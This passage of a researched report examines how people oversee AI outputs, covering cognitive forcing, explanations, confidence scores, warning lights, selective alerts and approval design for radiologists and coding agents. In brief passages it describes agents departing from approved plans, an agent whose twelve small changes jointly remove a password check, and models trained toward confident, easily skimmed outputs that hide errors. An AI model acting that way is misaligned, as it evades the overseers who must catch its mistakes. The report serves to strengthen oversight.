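If nearly all of the hospital's radiologists miss too many seeded errors, the cause is probably what the screen shows them or how much they have to review, both of which the hospital can change. A change is clearly worth keeping if it raises radiologists' sensitivity (d′). If it only shifts their criterion (c), its value depends on how often the tool is wrong and how serious each kind of mistake is.

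Experiments on such changes have had mixed results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice. The design change helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, who may lack the knowledge to benefit from a better display.

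### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A radiologist who sees the tool's flag first may never form an independent opinion of the scan. The hospital can prevent this by hiding the flag until the radiologist has recorded a diagnosis, as in the practice sessions. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing, because they make people think about a case before they can accept the AI's answer.

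In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals and tested three ways of presenting an AI's suggestions. Some participants chose before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they clicked. Overall, these participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who immediately saw a suggestion with an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others.

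People sometimes abandon an answer even after committing to it. The West Point cadets judged each aircraft before receiving advice, and still switched to a wrong answer in about 8% of the trials with wrong advice. However, committing first leaves a record, which is one reason Mitchell and colleagues recommend it. An auditor who has the first diagnosis, the tool's output and the final report can see when a radiologist gave up a right answer. The final report alone doesn't show whether the radiologist deferred to the tool or independently agreed with it.

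The main drawback is that the radiologist has to read every scan in full, so the tool can catch missed bleeds but no longer saves reading time. A hospital that wants to save time could hide the flag on only a random tenth of scans. At three minutes per scan, reading that tenth of the 3,902 Stockholm scans in full would take about 20 hours, compared with 195 hours for all of them.

The hospital also has to hide indirect signs of the tool's result. If the tool has moved a scan to the top of the queue, the radiologist knows before opening the images that the tool found something.

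### Explanations

An explanation should help an overseer notice bad reasoning. If the CT tool reports a bleed along the membrane between the two halves of the brain, a radiologist who knows that tools often go wrong there has a reason to look again. But an explanation can also make a false alarm seem well founded.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of explanation on 208 people who assessed factual claims. An AI system had judged each of eight claims true or false, and was wrong about half of them. Everyone saw its verdict and a certainty score, and could open two source documents in the same window. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of why the system was more or less certain. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. The table's last column treats "do more research"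 as the intervention.

| | Used a right verdict | Used a wrong verdict | People who opened every document | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% | 0.98 |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% | 0.98 |
| Explanation of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% | 1.03 |

The explanations barely changed how well people could tell right verdicts from wrong ones, but people who were given an explanation read fewer of the documents. Reading less did no measurable harm, perhaps because participants went to the documents when an explanation looked weak. They would have been less protected against an explanation that convincingly misreported its sources.

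People still rated the explanations more helpful than a bare restatement of the verdict. So a hospital that chose its display by asking radiologists which one they found helpful might pick one that doesn't improve their catch rate.

### Evidence and source links

Checking a source can give an overseer information that the system's own explanation cannot. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on chatbots and other AI advisers that sometimes give false answers. Source citations and visible inconsistencies tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may only make it feel complete.

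However, most people don't follow links. In one earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues discuss, participants clicked on at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. The sources still seemed to help, possibly because people recognised reputable names. All of those links led to accurate information, so trusting sources without opening them would be risky with a system that cites a respectable source for something it does not say.

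In the fact-checking experiment, where the documents opened beside the verdict, all but three of the 208 participants opened at least one. Easy access probably explains much of the difference, but these participants also had up to five minutes per claim and no other work to do. Every group could open the documents, so the experiment does not show how much the documents improved decisions.

Evidence can also mislead. Warren and colleagues did not name the sources, and some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign of reliability.

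The CT tool could do the equivalent of embedding a document by opening last year's scan at the same position as the flag. This removes the step that a hurried radiologist is most likely to skip. But four of the students in the spacecraft simulator opened all the right readings without taking in enough of them, so the hospital would still have to test whether radiologists use what they see.

### Confidence displays

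A confidence score should direct attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. For this to work, the score has to be calibrated, meaning about 90% of the outputs with a score of 90% are right. The hospital can check this against scans with known diagnoses. About 80% of the best Stockholm tool's flags were correct, so the average score on them should have been about 80%. If the tool had shown 95% on most of them, radiologists would have had good reason to ignore the score.

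People seem to follow a score whether or not it is informative. Warren and colleagues chose their claims so that the system was right equally often at high and low certainty. Participants still used 62.6% of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty. With only eight claims, other differences between the claims could explain part of the gap. But if the gap is real, a badly calibrated score would do harm by drawing attention away from confident errors.

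Language models make this harder. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that these models often sound certain partly because the human raters involved in their training tend to prefer confident answers, even wrong ones. A confident tone is therefore weak evidence that a draft report is reliable, and a score the model gives itself needs the same calibration test as any other score.

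### Second opinions from the same system

A second opinion is useful if its errors differ from those of the first. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested how people use additional opinions from a single AI system. They asked 240 people with experience of buying or assessing used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. An AI system gave an overall verdict based on photographs and technical specifications, and was correct for 75% of the cars. Some participants also saw its verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone. Half of the participants also got written explanations.

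| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations added |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Decided correctly | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.31 | 0.56 |

The last two rows follow from the first two if an override counts as the intervention. The difference in d′ is small enough to be chance, but the criterion became much more lenient. If people had kept their original criterion, the gain in d′ would have raised overrides of wrong advice from 43.8% to only about 45%. Instead, the richer display made people more willing to follow the AI in general, and they caught fewer of its errors.

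They also made more correct decisions, because the AI judged prices better than they did. Across the experiment, about two-thirds of overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Someone who accepted every AI verdict would have scored 75%, well above the average in any group.

The value of the richer display therefore depends on how much worse it is to accept wrong advice than to reject right advice. In this experiment, the display did more good than harm only if accepting wrong advice was less than about 3.4 times as bad. If it changed radiologists' behaviour by the same amounts, that limit would be about 80 times at the Stockholm error rate of 1.4%. At the hospital's invented prices, a missed bleed costs 1,000 times as much as a review, so the display would do more harm than good despite raising the share of correct decisions.

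The change came almost entirely from cars on which the two separate verdicts agreed. When people saw this agreement, the share of right advice they followed rose from 70.8% to 80.0%, but the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. Mishra and colleagues had selected the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed, which means agreement was no evidence that the advice was right. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so an error about car prices could have affected both.

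In a real system, disagreement between a tool's flag and its draft report may well predict errors. The participants received no feedback on their decisions, so they could not have learned whether it did. A hospital that finds such a link should tell its radiologists how much more often the tool is wrong when the two disagree. It should not present agreement between them as confirmation.

### A traffic light from three other models

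Opinions from different models should be more independent. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a warning built this way in a trial of 72 physicians with AI training. The physicians worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained clinically significant errors that the researchers had deliberately inserted. A random half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging ratings from three language models of different families.

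Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In Qazi's earlier trial, errors in half the cases had lowered physicians' scores by about 14 points. If errors lowered scores as much here, the cues recovered roughly half of the loss, though the interval allows for much less or nearly all of it.

The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. The traffic light probably contributed more, because the benchmark figure was the same for every case and did not show which three had errors. Blanchard and colleagues report that an even less specific cue, a general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice.

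The average gain also does not show what happens when the rating is wrong. A hypothetical physician might reject 50% of wrong recommendations without the light, but 80% of those marked red and 30% of those marked green with it. Some drop under a green light is likely, because people in the car-price experiment caught fewer errors when the AI's verdicts agreed. The overall catch rate depends on what share of wrong recommendations the three models mark red.

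| Wrong recommendations marked red | Physician's overall catch rate |
|---|---|
| 80% | 70% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 40% | 50%, the same as without the light |
| 20% | 40% |

The light also costs something when it marks a right recommendation red, since some physicians will then reject good advice.

Planted errors are probably a favourable test, because other models may easily spot errors that researchers wrote into the recommendations. Those models are more likely to share the mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself, because companies train their models on much of the same material. The three CT tools in Stockholm also shared a weakness.

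Before relying on a warning light, the hospital could measure how much radiologists over-trust it. It would give them wrong drafts marked green, right drafts marked red, and correctly marked drafts, and score their results on each kind separately. If they caught far fewer of the wrong drafts marked green than of those with no light, the hospital could show only the red lights.

### Selective alerts

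A selective alert interrupts the overseer only when a case looks doubtful. Mishra and colleagues propose an alert that shows the separate verdicts only when they differ. This would avoid the false reassurance from agreement, but the researchers have not tested it, and people in their experiment did not use disagreement when they saw it.

When errors are rare, even a low rate of false alerts can make most alerts unjustified. Suppose an alert marks 80% of wrong drafts and 5% of right ones. Among 1,000 drafts with 14 errors, it would mark about 11 wrong drafts and 49 right ones, so fewer than one alert in five would be justified. If it marked only 1% of right drafts, there would be about 10 false alerts, and about half of all alerts would be justified.

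People respond less to alerts as they receive more of them. In 2017, Jessica Ancker and colleagues reported that primary-care clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a visit. A hospital should therefore turn off an alert that rarely leads to a correction, even if it is occasionally right.

An alert can also make unmarked drafts seem safe. In the example, three wrong drafts are unmarked. Suppose radiologists' catch rate rises from 60% to 80% on marked drafts and falls from 60% to 40% on unmarked ones. They would catch about two more errors among the marked drafts and about half an error fewer among the unmarked ones. The alert would still be worthwhile, but only because it finds most of the errors.

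In a long text, an alert can point to a single doubtful sentence. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people can accept one part of a language model's answer and reject another, so a simple count of accepted and rejected answers misses much of what they do. When the hospital measures success, it should therefore count one error caught and one missed if a radiologist corrects the location of a bleed but leaves a wrong recommendation for treatment.

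### Interfaces that overseers helped to design

A screen's layout can lead people into the wrong task. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, one participant knew that the task was to oversee an AI system's grading, but said that because of the layout, "I reverted to old habits of grading exams." When the 12 participants later designed their own screens on paper, two of the four groups left out the accept button for individual answers and kept only a button to finish the whole task. Another idea was to separate finding errors from fixing them.

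They also wanted to sort the answers. Some groups put borderline grades first, because a small error there could make a student fail. One participant would have started with the answers on which the AI was least confident. Sorting makes better use of limited time than grading the answers in order. But removing the accept button means a single click releases many answers nobody has read. That is reasonable if the organisation has decided to review a sample, but dangerous if it is counting on someone to check each output.

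*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* went further by testing a new interface with university tutors during about three weeks of real work. The tutors liked being able to share odd conversations with one another, which gave them a sense of community. They also used some features in ways the designers had not intended. One tutor used a button for messaging students to send corrections about the AI, presumably because the official channel seemed to have no effect.

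The interface could not define what the assistant was supposed to do. One tutor objected to a behaviour in one conversation and to its opposite in another, and others asked for common guidance. The researchers conclude that someone in the teaching team has to choose the standard and take responsibility for it. A standard matters for measurement as well as morale, because an organisation cannot calculate a catch rate until it has defined what counts as an error.

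Two features that make reviewing more enjoyable could weaken oversight. The tutors' filter favoured stimulating conversations, but errors may be just as common in dull ones, so some of the conversations each reviewer checks should be chosen at random. Some tutors also valued learning from the assistant's answers, but the researchers warn that overseers who learn a subject from a system may come to judge the system by its own standards.

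Neither study measured how many errors people caught. The workshop designs were paper prototypes, and only eight tutors took part in the longer study. These studies are useful for finding out why overseers lose interest or misunderstand their role, and a hospital should ask its own radiologists similar questions before buying new software.

### Fewer and better-chosen approvals

Better screens are of little help to someone who has to approve hundreds of requests. An organisation can instead send a person only the requests that need human judgment, which Mitchell and colleagues call bounded autonomy. If s is the share of dangerous actions that the rules send to a person, and h is the share of those that the person stops, then

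share of dangerous actions stopped by a person = s × h

In a hypothetical example, a developer who sees every request stops 10% of the dangerous ones, which is close to the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers achieved. A filter then passes on only a tenth of the requests, including 80% of the dangerous ones. If the developer stops half of the dangerous requests that reach them, the share of all dangerous requests stopped rises to 40%. The filter helps as long as the developer stops more than 12.5% of the dangerous requests it passes on. The other 20% of dangerous actions never reach the developer, so the organisation needs automatic blocks, backups or a way to undo them.

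Reviewing larger units of work can help too. An agent might make 12 small changes to a program that each look harmless but together remove the check on users' passwords. A developer who approves them one by one could easily miss this, but might notice it when reading all 12 as a batch. Mitchell and colleagues recommend batch review for this reason, along with automated checks of anything that requires no judgment. However, the agent may do something irreversible before the batch is reviewed, so irreversible actions still need approval in advance.

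Reviewing a plan before the agent starts avoids that problem, and Claude Code's users already reject plans far more often than individual actions. But the agent may not follow its plan, and Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews in which experienced developers treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. The software should therefore compare each action with the approved plan and check with the developer if the agent departs from it, for example by opening a database that the plan did not mention.

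### Limits on sessions and freedom to refuse

Besides rotation, Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks and shared shifts for long jobs. European rules already require such breaks for airport security staff, who may normally read X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, followed by at least 10 minutes without images.

A four-month field study by Daniela Buser, Adrian Schwaninger and colleagues, published in 2023, suggests that the right time limit depends on workload. It followed 22 screeners who read images for up to an hour. Their detection rate held steady when the flow of bags was light or average. When it was heavy, they worked faster as time went on and missed more threats. If the same holds for people overseeing AI, they would need shorter sessions on busy days, when a hospital or company is least inclined to grant them. For coding agents, a cap on the number of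 approvals may work better than a cap on minutes, because requests arrive at uneven rates.

Overseers also need to be able to reject an output without taking on extra work. Beck and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct each one they rejected. A hospital could let radiologists reject a draft with one click and pass the scan to a colleague who reads it from scratch. This would separate finding errors from fixing them, as some workshop participants wanted.

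Targets can penalise reviewers for rejecting an AI output even if the rules permit it. Suppose a radiology department expects 20 drafts an hour, or three minutes each, and writing a new report takes 12 minutes. A radiologist who rejects a draft and replaces it falls several drafts behind. The department could count each replacement as four drafts, or drop the target altogether. Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to remove targets that discourage scrutiny and to reward good oversight. They also would not give the oversight role to anyone who benefits when an output is approved.

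These protections could encourage needless refusals, especially if rejecting a draft is an easy way to pass on a difficult scan. The second reader who checks changed drafts should therefore check some rejected ones too. A slow radiologist may be the one catching the errors, so the hospital needs to know how many rejections were right before it criticises anyone for slowing the work.

### How well the evidence supports the proposals for AI agents

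Mitchell and colleagues group their proposals into six families. Their position paper reports no experiment, so the support for each family comes from other people's work, mostly on different tasks.

| Family | Examples | Most relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Record a view first; state what evidence would change it; choose between alternatives | Cognitive forcing reduced acceptance of wrong advice in an online experiment |
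| Decision design | Limit what needs approval; review work in batches; automate simple checks | A classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did |
| Behavioural monitoring | Track review times, overrides and requests for evidence; plant known errors | Planted threats can measure detection at airports; the other signals are ambiguous |
| Training and exercises | Work without the AI; practise judging its output | Students who had seen an aid fail caught more of its failures |
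| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation, shifts | Attention experiments and the airport study |
| Role design | Choose qualified people; separate roles; change incentives | Indirect: people accepted more errors when rejecting one meant extra work |

The monitoring proposals carry the clearest risks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that they amount to workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge performance. The measures are also easy to game. A radiologist who knows the hospital records review times can leave a draft open while answering email. Even accurate times are ambiguous, because a shorter review may reflect fatigue or growing skill.

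They suggest that missing a planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A break takes little time, so a single miss is enough to justify one, but retraining requires more evidence.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. The experiments give each side some support. Students in the spacecraft simulator adapted after a failure, but they had much better feedback than users of an agent may get.

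Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The experiments on fact-checking and car prices support them, since explanations did little or nothing to help people recognise wrong advice. More information also doesn't help people whose workload leaves them no time to read it.

The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as AI systems become better aligned with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this will happen, and that laws require oversight now. A narrower version of the objection is harder to dismiss. Where an automated check already catches more errors than people do, as in Anthropic's test, asking people to approve every action uses attention they could spend on decisions the check handles badly.

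Commercial pressure may work against most of these measures, because providers compete for users and users tend to dislike designs that slow them down. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains an agent on its users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the training could favour confident, easily skimmed summaries that make errors harder to notice. They do not show that this has happened. A hospital or company buying such a system could ask the provider whether it trains on approvals, and could use seeded errors to test whether its staff catch fewer mistakes after each update.
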